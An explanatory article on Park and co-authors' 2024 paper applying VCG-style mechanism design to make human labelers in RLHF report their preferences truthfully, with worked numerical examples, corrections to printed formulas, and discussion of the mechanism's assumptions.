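# Chanwoo Park and co-authors on mechanism design for strategic human labelers in RLHF

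## How a labeler can gain by misreporting her preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used way of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. These people, called labelers, often disagree. Because the developer combines their feedback into one model, each labeler has some influence over the answers everyone gets, and she may get a model closer to her liking by exaggerating her preferences than by reporting them honestly. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to write rules under which self-interested people do best by being honest. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply it to RLHF by charging each labeler for her report's effect on the others.

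The paper first appeared on 30 April 2024, and a revision followed on 27 May. Its five authors are Chanwoo Park, Mingyang Liu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar of MIT, and Kaiqing Zhang of the University of Maryland, College Park. Park was then a second-year doctoral student advised by Ozdaglar. The group presented the work at the *Workshop on Theoretical Foundations of Foundation Models (TF2M)* at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Park's publication list, which includes conference papers from 2025, still classes it as a preprint.

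### From judgments to a trained model

RLHF starts from a model that can already write fluent text. The model produces two or more answers to the same question, and a labeler marks the one she prefers. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that scores answers, with higher scores for those people tended to prefer. The fit usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a labeler prefers answer a to answer b is 1/(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))), where r is the reward. Equal rewards therefore mean an even chance, and a wide gap means the labeler almost certainly prefers the answer with the higher reward. Finally, the developer tunes the language model to produce answers with high reward, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

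This procedure makes no allowance for disagreement. Suppose that 70 of 100 labelers firmly prefer a blunt answer and 30 just as firmly prefer a gentle one. A single reward model fits their choices best by scoring the blunt answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. That gap describes a person who would choose the blunt answer 70% of the time, and none of the 100 labelers is like that. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) criticize standard RLHF for averaging over real differences and so performing poorly for particular subgroups. Anyone who trains one reward model on people who disagree is therefore combining their preferences, whether or not she has thought about how. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer et al. (2024) argue that how to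 combine them is a question for social choice, the theory of turning many people's preferences into one collective decision.

Park and colleagues respond with personalization and aggregation. Personalization means learning several reward models, either one for each labeler, built on a shared representation, or one for each cluster of labelers. More models fit people's differences better, but each has less data to learn from.

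Aggregation keeps a single model and explicitly combines the labelers' feedback. One method estimates a reward function for each labeler and then merges them, for instance by the utilitarian rule (maximize the total) or by Leximin (do as well as possible for the worst-off labeler, then for the next worst-off, and so on). The other method merges the labelers' stated preferences without using individual rewards. Park and colleagues study strategic labelers under this second method.

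### Opinions and how to pool them

In this second method, a labeler gives an opinion, which is a list of probabilities that sum to one and show how much she favors each candidate answer. With two answers, (0.55, 0.45) expresses a slight preference for the first and (0.95, 0.05) a strong one. A labeler who could only choose one answer would give the same response in both cases. With probabilities, the developer doesn't have to infer the strength of a preference from many repeated choices, but a labeler can exaggerate hers. Here $p_i$ is the opinion that labeler i really holds, which only she can see, and $P_i$ is the one she reports.

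A pooling rule turns the N reported opinions into one pooled opinion. Park and colleagues use a family of rules with a single adjustable number, α. For each answer a, the rule takes a power mean of the probabilities that the labelers gave it, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$\text{Pool}_\alpha(a) = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i(a)^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}}{\sum_{b}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i(b)^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}}$$

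At α = 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. At α = 0, the formula would divide by zero, so we use its limit, the geometric mean (the N-th root of the product of the probabilities), again rescaled. As α goes to minus infinity, the power mean falls toward the lowest probability that any labeler gave the answer, and the rule becomes a normalized minimum.

Lowering α gives more weight to whoever likes an answer least. If one labeler assigns an answer 0.9 and another assigns it 0.1, then before rescaling the arithmetic mean is 0.5, the geometric mean 0.3 and the minimum 0.1. A developer might well want a low α, since it keeps an answer from winning when most people find it mildly amusing but a few find it abhorrent. The choice of α therefore affects both how far people in the minority are protected and how much one person can achieve by misreporting.

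Park and colleagues then train the language model on the pooled opinions. They adapt direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO raises the probability that the language model gives the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the original model as the baseline. Their version, POP-DPO (for probabilistic opinion pooling), uses the pooled opinion on each question where ordinary DPO would use one person's verdict. If the pooled opinion on two answers is (1/3, 2/3), the second answer counts as preferred with weight 2/3 and the first with weight 1/3.

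With those weights, the loss is lowest when the model's odds between the two answers equal the original model's odds multiplied by the pooled odds raised to the power 1/β. The setting β controls how closely training holds the model to the original. Since β is usually well below one, a modest shift in the pooled odds can cause a large shift in the model's odds.

### One labeler against the rest

Park and colleagues show the problem with an example that applies the minimum rule to two candidate answers. One labeler holds the opinion (0.6, 0.4), and all the others hold (0.2, 0.8). If everyone reports honestly, the lowest probabilities for the two answers are 0.2 and 0.4, which rescale to a pooled opinion of (1/3, 2/3). The labeler who wanted 0.6 on the first answer gets about 0.33.

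Now suppose she chooses her report to make the pooled opinion match her own. The others fix the minimum for the first answer at 0.2, and she cannot raise it. But she can lower the minimum for the second answer, because she already likes that answer less than anyone else does. If she reports x for the second answer, she needs 0.2/(0.2 + x) = 0.6, which gives x = 2/15. So she reports (13/15, 2/15). The minima become 3/15 and 2/15, and the pooled opinion is (0.6, 0.4), which is her own. On the first answer, the gap between the pooled opinion and the others' opinion triples, from 0.13 to 0.4. This result does not depend on how many honest colleagues she has.

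The minimum is an extreme rule, so it is worth running the same opinions through the other two, here with three labelers in all.

| Pooling rule | Pooled weight on the first answer if she is honest | Report that brings the pool closest to her opinion | Pooled weight after that report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (α = 1) | 0.33 | (1, 0) | 0.47 |
| Normalized geometric mean (α = 0) | 0.31 | (54/55, 1/55) | 0.60 |
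| Normalized minimum (α → −∞) | 0.33 | (13/15, 2/15) | 0.60 |

A labeler can gain by exaggerating under all three rules, though not equally. With the arithmetic mean, she falls short of her goal even when she claims to be certain, and her influence shrinks as the group grows. Among ten labelers, she can move the pool only from 0.24 to 0.28. With the geometric mean, she can still reach 0.6 among ten, but only by reporting odds of about 15 million to one, which any sensible limit on extreme reports would rule out. The minimum rule doesn't require such a conspicuous report. In this example, at least, it protects a lone dissenter the most and also gives her the most room to manipulate.

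The effect of her misreport on the trained model depends on β. Under the minimum rule, the misreport triples the pooled odds on the first answer, from 1:2 to 3:2. By the relation above, the model's odds then change by a factor of nine if β is 0.5, and by a factor of about 59,000 if β is 0.1, a common setting. These figures assume that the model fits the pooled opinion perfectly, which real training will only approximate, and Park and colleagues did not test POP-DPO in their experiments.

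Other ways of combining feedback have the same weakness. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines two methods designed for labelers with diverse preferences and proves that a labeler can profit from misreporting under either. One of them, MaxMin-RLHF, tries to do as well as possible for the least satisfied labeler, which is similar to the minimum rule. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, a single strategic labeler can make the outcome arbitrarily bad. The proof constructs a simple decision problem in which one labeler strongly disagrees with all the rest. She pretends to care intensely about a feature of the answers that nobody, including her, actually cares about, and this gives her great influence over what the system learns. This constructed case does not show how much harm to expect in an ordinary dataset.

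### Misreporting, disagreement, error and sabotage

A labeler's data may look odd for reasons other than strategic misreporting. A labeler who reports (0.6, 0.4) when her colleagues report (0.2, 0.8), because that is what she thinks, is doing her job, and a reasonable pooling rule should take account of her opinion. A tired labeler who enters the wrong numbers does misreport her opinion, but not on purpose, and across many labelers such errors partly cancel. Someone who poisons the training data wants the model to fail or to carry a hidden flaw, and may have no opinion about the answers.

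The strategic labeler wants a model that is good by her own standard. She misreports only because doing so brings the model closer to that standard, so changing the rules can change her behavior. A rule change would do little about fatigue, and perhaps nothing about a saboteur who is willing to pay for the damage. Filtering the data doesn't help much against the strategic labeler, because the report (13/15, 2/15) isn't unusual and another labeler might sincerely hold that opinion. Whether real labelers calculate the way she does is a separate, empirical question.

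### What it means for a mechanism to be truthful

The majority in the example can misreport too. Suppose one of them guesses what the last labeler is doing and reports (1/30, 29/30). The minima are now 1/30 and 4/30, and the pool returns to (0.2, 0.8), exactly what the majority wanted. The last labeler's best reply is then (44/45, 1/45), which restores (0.6, 0.4). The two sides can continue like this, reporting ever more extreme opinions that nobody holds. At each step, the best report depends on a guess about what the others will report.

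Game theorists call a strategy dominant if it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever everyone else does. In a majority vote between two answers, voting for the answer you prefer is dominant, since your vote either changes nothing or helps that answer. Under the minimum rule, the last labeler has no dominant strategy, because her best report depends on what the others report. It is (13/15, 2/15) if the others are honest and (44/45, 1/45) if one of them misreports to counter her. If the others all reported her own opinion, her best report would be her true opinion.

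Park and colleagues look for a mechanism, meaning a pooling rule together with a charge for each labeler, under which honesty is dominant for everyone. They measure a labeler's dissatisfaction by a distance d between the pooled opinion and her true one, and add her charge $c_i$ to it. Let $P_{-i}$ stand for the reports of all the other labelers. The mechanism is truthful if, for every labeler i, every true opinion $p_i$, every alternative report $P_i$ and every possible $P_{-i}$,

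$$d\big(p_i, \text{Pool}(p_i, P_{-i})\big) + c_i(p_i, P_{-i}) \;\le\; d\big(p_i, \text{Pool}(P_i, P_{-i})\big) + c_i(P_i, P_{-i}).$$

The left side is what she bears if she is honest, and the right side is what she bears if she reports $P_i$ instead. Economists call a mechanism that meets this condition dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC), and computer scientists often call it strategyproof. The condition is demanding because it must hold even when the other labelers lie, collude or make mistakes. So a labeler needs to know nothing about the others to see that honesty is safe. The condition allows ties, so a lie may sometimes leave her no worse off than honesty would, but it can never leave her better off.

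Without charges, the minimum rule fails this test in the example. The last labeler is some positive distance from the pool if she reports honestly, and she can reduce that distance to zero by reporting (13/15, 2/15). A charge can remove her incentive to misreport if misreporting raises what she pays by at least as much as it reduces her distance.

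## Charging labelers for their effect on others

On each question, Park and colleagues define a labeler's utility as minus the sum of her distance from the pool and her charge:

$$u_i = -d\big(p_i, \text{Pool}(P_1,\dots,P_N)\big) - c_i(P_1,\dots,P_N).$$

The developer has to compute both the pool and the charge from the labelers' reports alone. Each labeler's utility is quasi-linear, meaning that one more unit of charge always lowers her utility as much as one more unit of distance, however much she has already paid. Her welfare is the distance term alone, $-d(p_i, \text{Pool})$. Social welfare is the sum of this term over all labelers, so it excludes the charges.

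A labeler who exaggerates also pushes the pooled result away from the other labelers' preferences, as in the minimum-rule example, but she doesn't bear that harm. Park and colleagues therefore charge her for it, using a formula from auction theory.

### The VCG mechanism

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism generalizes a simple auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, gives the example of four people who bid 2, 6, 4 and 1 for one item. The person who bid 6 wins and pays 4. Without her, the item would have gone to someone who values it at 4, so her payment equals the value the others lose because she takes part. Her bid decides whether she wins but not what she pays. She would still win and pay 4 if she bid 5 or 10, but if she bid 3, she would miss out on an item worth 6 to her that she could have had for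 4.

In the general version, there is a set of possible outcomes, and each participant i reports a value $b_i(x)$ for every outcome x. The mechanism picks the outcome x* with the highest total reported value and charges participant i

$$c_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(x^*).$$

The first sum is the most the others could have had without her, and the second is what they get when she takes part. Lecture notes on *Algorithmic Game Theory* from the University of Bonn call the difference her externality. VCG is a common starting point for paying or charging labelers, and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that several proposals for truthful RLHF extend it.

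### From bids to opinions

When labelers judge answers, the outcome is the pooled opinion. Park and colleagues treat labeler j's report as a bid of $-d(P_j, p)$ on every possible pool p. She values a pool less the farther it lies from the opinion she reported. Maximizing total value then means minimizing total distance, and the VCG formulas become their Equation 5.1:

$$\text{Pool}(P) = \arg\min_{p} \sum_{i=1}^{N} d(P_i, p), \qquad c_i(P) = \sum_{j \neq i} d\big(P_j, \text{Pool}(P)\big) - \min_{p} \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, p).$$

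The developer chooses the pool with the smallest total distance to all the reports. Labeler i then pays the total distance from that pool to the others' reports, minus the smallest total possible for those reports without hers. This charge is never negative, and it is zero if the developer could have chosen the same pool without her report.

The equation above corrects a slip in the printed version, where the sums in the charge run over the other labelers j but contain $P_i$, labeler i's own report. Read literally, the printed formula would charge her N − 1 times for her own distance from the pool. The proof in the appendix shows that $P_j$ was intended, because it uses $-d(P_j, p)$ as the bid.

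### Why honesty is her best report

Park and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 that the mechanism in Equation 5.1 is truthful and maximizes social welfare. They do this by pointing out that it is VCG with a particular kind of bid. The lecture slides *The VCG Mechanism* give the short general argument.

Fix the other labelers' reports, whatever they are. If the pool ends up at x, labeler i bears a total of

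$$d(p_i, x) + \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, x) - \min_{p} \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, p).$$

She can't affect the last term, because it contains only other people's reports. She therefore wants the pool x that minimizes

$$F_i(x) = d(p_i, x) + \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, x),$$

which is her own true distance plus the others' reported distances. Her report matters to her only through the x it produces. By Equation 5.1, the developer picks the x that minimizes $d(P_i, x) + \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, x)$. If she reports $P_i = p_i$, that expression is exactly $F_i(x)$, and the developer finds the very pool she would have chosen for herself. If she reports anything else, the developer minimizes a different function. The resulting x may happen to do as well on $F_i$, but it can't do better.

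Since the others' reports were arbitrary, honesty is a dominant strategy. If everyone is honest, the reported distances are the true ones, so the pool minimizes the labelers' total dissatisfaction.

The proof only requires that the function d have a minimum and accurately describe the labeler's dissatisfaction. Unlike a distance in geometry, d need not be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality. But it is a strong assumption that d describes dissatisfaction accurately, and another that every labeler trades distance against money at the same rate.

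The same expression also shows that an honest labeler does at least as well as if the developer had left her out. Without her, the developer would pick the others' favorite pool. That pool is still available when she takes part, so choosing x to minimize $F_i$ keeps the sum of her distance and charge no larger than her distance from that pool.

### Why this is easier to compute than VCG in general

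VCG is often impractical. In an auction, a bidder may value a combination of items differently from the sum of its parts, and 20 items can form more than a million combinations. *vcg mechanism*, a set of lecture notes from Brown University, points out that describing one bidder's values can take exponential time and space. Finding the best allocation can then be NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

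Park and colleagues avoid both difficulties, even though there are infinitely many possible outcomes, since the pool can be any probability vector. Each labeler reports a single opinion, made up of one number per answer, and the function d turns it into a value for every possible pool. If d is convex in the pool (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), gradient descent finds the best pool by repeatedly stepping downhill. Computing all the charges takes one minimization with every labeler included and one more with each labeler left out in turn. For the pooling rules in the paper, an explicit formula gives the minimum without gradient descent.

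The saving comes from restricting what a labeler can express. An auction bidder may attach any value to any outcome, but a labeler can only state the point she likes best, and the developer uses a formula to calculate how much she dislikes every other point.

### A worked example

Park and colleagues give no numerical example of the charge, but one is easy to work out with the opinions used earlier. Two labelers report (0.2, 0.8), and the third truly holds (0.6, 0.4). The developer pools by the arithmetic mean. For d, take the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

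$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The distance is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and it depends on which comes first. Here the labeler's opinion comes first and the pool second, so the arithmetic mean is the pool that minimizes total distance, as Equation 5.1 requires.

| Third labeler's report | Pooled weight on the first answer | Her distance | Her charge | Total |
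|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.20 | 0.382 | 0 | 0.382 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.27 | 0.244 | 0.024 | 0.268 |
| (0.6, 0.4), honest | 0.33 | 0.148 | 0.087 | 0.236 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.081 | 0.183 | 0.264 |
| (1, 0) | 0.47 | 0.036 | 0.310 | 0.346 |

(Totals come from unrounded figures.) Without the charge, she would report (1, 0), which cuts her distance from 0.148 to 0.036. With the charge, that lie still reduces her distance by 0.112 but raises her charge by 0.222. Understating her view doesn't help her either. If she copies the majority, she avoids the whole charge but ends up 0.382 away from the pool.

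With the misprinted subscript, she would pay twice her own distance from the pool. Her total cost would then be 0.445 if she reported honestly and 0.382 if she copied the majority, so the formula would reward conformity.

In this setting, if $x$ is the pool under honest reporting and $x'$ is the pool after a labeler lies, her loss from the lie is $F_i(x') - F_i(x) = N \cdot \text{KL}(x \,\|\, x')$. For the report (1, 0), this is 3 × 0.0366, or 0.110, which matches the difference between 0.346 and 0.236. Every lie moves the mean, so every lie leaves her strictly worse off, whereas truthfulness requires only that no lie leave her better off.

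The two labelers in the majority each pay 0.019, and the dissenter pays 0.087, about four and a half times as much. All three are honest. The dissenter pays more because the charge is based on how much a labeler's opinion moves the pool, and unusual opinions move it more.

### How large the charge can get

For the arithmetic mean, the charge simplifies. Let m be the mean of the other labelers' reports and x the pool with everyone included. Without labeler i, the others' best pool would be m, so

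$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \big[\text{KL}(P_j \,\|\, x) - \text{KL}(P_j \,\|\, m)\big] = \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_a P_j(a) \ln \frac{m(a)}{x(a)} = (N-1)\,\text{KL}(m \,\|\, x).$$

The last step uses the fact that the others' reports add up to (N − 1)m. To find a labeler's charge, the developer needs only the pooled result with and without her report.

This formula also limits what anyone can pay. The pool x is a mix of m, with weight (N − 1)/N, and her own report, with weight 1/N. No answer can therefore have less weight in x than (N − 1)/N times its weight in m, and the ratio m(a)/x(a) is at most N/(N − 1). It follows that

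$$c_i \le (N-1) \ln \frac{N}{N-1} < 1.$$

She reaches the first bound only if she puts all her weight on answers that everyone else gives zero weight. That bound is 0.81 for three labelers and 0.995 for 100.

A labeler is charged far less for ordinary disagreement. Suppose 99 labelers report (0.2, 0.8) and one honestly reports (0.6, 0.4). The pooled value for the first answer rises from 0.2 to 0.204, and her charge is about 0.005. The charge for a given disagreement falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, because the harm to each of the other N − 1 labelers shrinks with the square of N.

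The incentive to be honest also shrinks in a large group. If that labeler claims (1, 0), she reduces her distance by about 0.010 but raises her charge by about 0.015, for a net loss of 0.005. Reporting honestly is still best for her, but a labeler who dislikes thinking about such small amounts, or who enjoys making a point, might ignore them.

### A distance for every pooling rule

Theorem 5.2 extends the result to the rest of the pooling family by giving each rule its own distance. For α other than 0 and 1, that distance is

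$$d_\alpha(P_i, p) = \frac{\text{sgn}(\alpha)}{1-\alpha}\left(1 - \sum_a P_i(a)^{\alpha}\, p(a)^{1-\alpha}\right),$$

where sgn(α) is 1 for positive α and −1 for negative α, which keeps the distance from going below zero. Park and colleagues describe it as a variant of the Rényi divergence, a family of measures related to KL. (Their definition prints the 1 inside the sum over answers. This adds a constant, which changes neither the pool nor the charge, but the distance approaches KL only with the 1 outside, as in their appendix.)

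The developer has to find the probability vector p that minimizes $\sum_i d_\alpha(P_i, p)$. Since its entries must sum to one, moving a little weight from one answer to another must not lower the total at the minimum. The derivative with respect to p(a) must therefore be the same for every answer a. That derivative is $-\text{sgn}(\alpha) \sum_i P_i(a)^\alpha p(a)^{-\alpha}$, so for some constant λ,

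$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\frac{P_i(a)}{p(a)}\right)^{\alpha} = \lambda \quad \text{for every answer } a.$$

Solving for p(a) gives

$$p(a) = \left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i(a)^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

and choosing λ so that the probabilities sum to one turns this into the pooling rule from the previous section. Because $d_\alpha$ is convex in p, this point is the minimum. Theorem 5.1 then supplies the charge.

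The link between these distances and these rules predates the mechanism. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) proves it for general weights and notes that an earlier work stated it without proof. Park and colleagues also consider the labelers' incentives. A rule that minimizes a sum of distances can serve as the outcome rule in VCG, so a suitable charge makes it truthful.

In the theorem, the distance is chosen to fit the rule. A developer who chooses α for other reasons, such as protecting minorities, therefore also makes an assumption about how labelers feel when the pooled result differs from their own opinion. The guarantee holds for labelers who do feel that way.

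### The order of the KL divergence at α = 0

At α = 0, the rule is the normalized geometric mean. The formula for $d_\alpha$ then gives zero for every pair of opinions, so Park and colleagues use the KL divergence instead. They don't specify the order of its arguments for this case. Elsewhere they put the labeler's opinion first, which is the wrong order for the geometric mean.

To see why, write out the total distance with the opinion first:

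$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{KL}(P_i \,\|\, p) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a P_i(a) \ln P_i(a) \;-\; N \sum_a \bar{P}(a) \ln p(a),$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the arithmetic mean of the reports. The first part doesn't depend on p, and the second is smallest at $p = \bar{P}$. So this order gives the arithmetic mean, the rule for α = 1. Park and colleagues' own appendix agrees, since it shows that $d_\alpha$ approaches KL with the opinion first as α goes to 1.

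With the pool first, the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{KL}(p \,\|\, P_i) = N\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, g) - N \ln Z,$$

where g is the normalized geometric mean and Z is the sum of the unnormalized geometric means over the answers. Z doesn't depend on p, and the KL term is zero at p = g. This is the order that Theorem 5.2 needs. The printed proof doesn't catch the problem, because its calculation uses $d_\alpha$ and so covers only α other than 0.

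The result is well established. *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* uses the asymmetry of KL to show that the arithmetic and geometric means are each optimal, and *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (Vo and Valera, 2026) restates which order of KL's arguments gives which mean. The result also fits the rest of the family, since dividing $d_\alpha$ by |α| leaves the pool unchanged for any given α, and the rescaled divergence approaches KL(p ‖ P_i) as α goes to 0.

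Both theorems hold at α = 0 once the order is corrected, but the correction changes the kind of labeler they describe. If her opinion comes first, her distance is infinite when the pool gives no weight to an answer she sees some merit in. If the pool comes first, her distance is infinite when the pool gives any weight to an answer she rules out. The geometric mean suits the second kind of labeler, since a single report of zero removes an answer from the pool.

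The mechanism charges labelers for using that power. By the same steps as before, the charge under the geometric mean is (N − 1) KL(x ‖ g), where g is the geometric pool of the others alone. In the three-labeler example, if the dissenter reports honestly, her distance is 0.169 and her charge is 0.070, for a total of 0.239. Reporting (54/55, 1/55) would reduce her distance to zero but raise her charge to 0.764. With 99 other labelers, her charge would be about 38 if she forced her own opinion on them in this way and about 0.003 if she reported honestly. The limit of 1 on the charge applies only to the arithmetic mean, under which no one can move a large group very far.

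The minimum rule is harder to handle because it is the limit as α goes to minus infinity, and Theorem 5.2 covers only finite α. The distances grow very rapidly as α approaches that limit. Between the dissenter's opinion (0.6, 0.4) and the pool (1/3, 2/3), $d_\alpha$ is about 10 at α = −10 and about 10²⁰ at α = −100. A developer can approximate the minimum rule with a large negative α and still have a formula for the charge, but only by assuming that labelers are extremely averse to even moderate disagreement.

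## The assumptions behind the guarantee

The proof that honesty is dominant assumes that a labeler's dissatisfaction matches the developer's distance measure d, and that she trades distance against money at the developer's rate. It also assumes that she acts alone, pays what she owes, knows her own opinion, and cares about the pooled opinion on each question. Real labelers may differ on all these points, and some of the differences matter much more than others.

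### Labelers who care more or less than the formula assumes

From the report (0.6, 0.4), the developer learns how a labeler divides her support between two answers, but not how much the question matters to her. The mechanism treats two people with the same opinion as equally unhappy with any given pool, even if one barely cares and the other is furious.

The arithmetic-mean example, in which two labelers report (0.2, 0.8) and the third holds (0.6, 0.4), can be extended to unequal stakes, a case Park and colleagues don't work through. Suppose each unit of distance bothers the third labeler more, or less, than the mechanism assumes.

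| How much she cares, relative to the assumption | Her best report | Total if honest | Total after her best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.087 | 0 |
| Half as much | (0.44, 0.56) | 0.162 | 0.145 |
| As much | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Twice as much | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.384 | 0.345 |

If she cares twice as much, she gains by exaggerating, because reporting (0.8, 0.2) moves the pool to 0.4, which the developer would have chosen if he had counted her as two people. If she cares half as much, she understates her view to reduce her charge. If she doesn't care at all, she does best by copying everyone else.

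Her best report now also depends on what the other labelers report, so she no longer has a dominant strategy. If she cares twice as much and the other two report (0.5, 0.5) instead, she should report (0.65, 0.35). The welfare result fails as well. Honest reports would leave the pool at 0.33, but 0.4 minimizes the labelers' true total dissatisfaction, so her lie improves welfare here.

The developer could fix this by asking each labeler for a stake as well as an opinion, multiplying her distance by the stake, and otherwise running VCG as before. The proof still holds. The labeler in the example would report (0.6, 0.4) with a stake of 2 and end up with the same total of 0.345, this time without lying. Under the arithmetic mean, her charge could then exceed 1, though it would always stay below her declared stake. The objection is that this is unfair, because a stake is an amount of money, so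 a labeler with money to spare can declare a large one and get more say over the model.

The developer also has to decide how many cents a unit of distance is worth. If he sets that rate at half its true value, every labeler cares twice as much as the formula assumes, and everyone with an unusual opinion has a reason to exaggerate.

Getting the shape of d wrong does less damage than getting its scale wrong, at least in this example, so I would worry much more about the scale. Suppose the third labeler's dissatisfaction follows the KL divergence with the pool as the first argument, while the developer assumes the other order. Her best report is then about (0.57, 0.43), and it lowers her total only from 0.2320 to 0.2316.

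### Labelers who act together

Two labelers who change their reports together can both gain, which is a well-known weakness of VCG. The paper has no example of this either, but four labelers are enough for one. Two hold (0.2, 0.8) and two hold (0.6, 0.4), with the same pooling rule and distance as before. The first two report honestly. Each member of the second pair then bears one of these totals:

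| | Her partner is honest | Her partner reports (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| She is honest | 0.109 | 0.061 |
| She reports (0.8, 0.2) | 0.130 | 0.081 |

If both exaggerate, each cuts her total from 0.109 to 0.081. This works because the developer uses the others' reports to measure the harm a labeler does, and one of those reports is now exaggerated too. Her partner appears to want a higher weight on the first answer than she really does, so pushing the pool that way looks less harmful than it is. The two honest labelers' totals rise from 0.119 to 0.253 each, partly because their charges more than double.

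Park and colleagues could fairly reply that such a pact is unstable. Each conspirator is better off being honest whatever her partner does. If the partner keeps the bargain, honesty gives her 0.061 rather than 0.081, where lower is better. If the partner breaks it, honesty gives her 0.109 rather than 0.130. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the dominant strategy, honesty, benefits the developer. Two strangers on a labeling platform would also find it hard to hold each other to the deal.

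A single labeler can gain by opening a second account. In the original three-labeler example, the dissenter's total is 0.236. If she reports her true opinion from two accounts, the pool moves to 0.4, and her distance plus both charges comes to 0.138. She misstates only the number of people who hold her opinion. A developer who charges labelers therefore also needs to verify their identities.

People who share a cause may not need a binding agreement to cooperate. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a game-theoretic study of users who collectively amplify content on recommendation platforms, cites grassroots movements as evidence that users act partly for other people's benefit. Someone who counts her allies' satisfaction as her own may keep to an agreement even though she would personally gain more by defecting.

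### Collecting the charge

Park and colleagues suggest that a regulator could collect the charge as a tax, or that the company could treat it as a negative payment. Few people would label data if they had to pay to do it, so a company would probably deduct the charge from labelers' wages.

Paying every labeler a flat wage per question doesn't change the incentives, because she receives it whatever she reports and it cancels from both sides of the truthfulness condition. The charge is always below 1 under the arithmetic mean, so a wage of one unit per question guarantees that no labeler owes money. In the three-labeler example, the two members of the majority would each receive 0.981 after the charge, and the dissenter would receive 0.913.

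The wage also has to make the work worth doing. An honest labeler does at least as well as if the developer had left her out, but that comparison ignores her time. If the wage only just covers the effort, people with unusual opinions will decline because they expect large charges, and the developer will miss the disagreement he set out to measure. He can prevent this by paying more.

Pay that varies with a worker's answers is already common. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) notes that labeling systems often use audited items to screen workers and to trigger bonuses or penalties. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recruited 90 annotators through the paid-study platform Prolific and promised a bonus to those who answered all the check questions correctly. Adjusting pay this way is therefore feasible, but these schemes compare a worker's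 answer with a known correct one, while the VCG charge depends on what the other labelers think. Combining the two would also create a conflict, because a labeler who expects a bonus for matching the developer's answer has a reason to report that answer instead of her opinion.

Two later papers develop methods that avoid payments. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says payments are often impractical, and Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that they make billing complicated. I find the objection overstated for paid contractors, since the developer already keeps a payroll. It is much stronger for ordinary users who click a thumbs-up button, because they earn no wage to deduct from.

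### Caring about the model instead of the pool

Park and colleagues assume that labelers care about the pooled opinion. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead assumes that labelers want to influence what the trained model does and care about preference estimates only as a means to that end. The second assumption seems right to me, because nobody outside the company sees the pooled opinion.

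The difference matters because training changes the odds. If the starting model gives two answers an even chance and β is 0.5, a perfectly fitted model's odds are the square of the pooled odds. In the three-labeler example, honest reports give the first answer a pooled probability of 0.33, but the trained model gives it only 0.20. If the dissenter's dissatisfaction is the distance from her opinion to the model's probabilities, her dissatisfaction and charge total 0.469 when she is honest and 0.364 when she reports (0.8, 0.2), so the charge no longer deters her from misreporting.

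Labelers would have a reason to lie even if they all agreed. If all three hold the opinion (0.6, 0.4), the pooled opinion is also (0.6, 0.4), but the model gives the first answer a probability of 0.69. Each labeler would gain a little by understating her preference for that answer.

VCG can handle this in principle, since it works for any set of outcomes. The developer would treat the model's behavior as the outcome, minimize the labelers' total distance from it, and include the penalty for drifting from the starting model as a fixed term. But what the model learns from one question affects its answers to others, so the developer could no longer compute the charges question by question. To find each labeler's charge, he would have to train the model again without her data, which would take a lot of computation.

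Developers often collect feedback in rounds, and Hao and Duan point out that this gives labelers more room to misreport to gain long-term influence. A charge based only on a labeler's effect on the current pool doesn't account for any advantage the labeler gains in later rounds.

The welfare claim also covers only the labelers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explicitly assumes that they represent the population whose preferences the model should follow. If they don't, a mechanism that serves them perfectly can still serve the model's users badly.

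### Whether real labelers misreport strategically

Researchers mostly assume that paid annotators misreport to steer a language model, and there is little direct evidence of it, even in work from 2025 and 2026. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists strategic and ideologically motivated labelers as possibilities, alongside inattentive ones. Hao and Duan tested their method on simulated labelers with randomly generated preferences.

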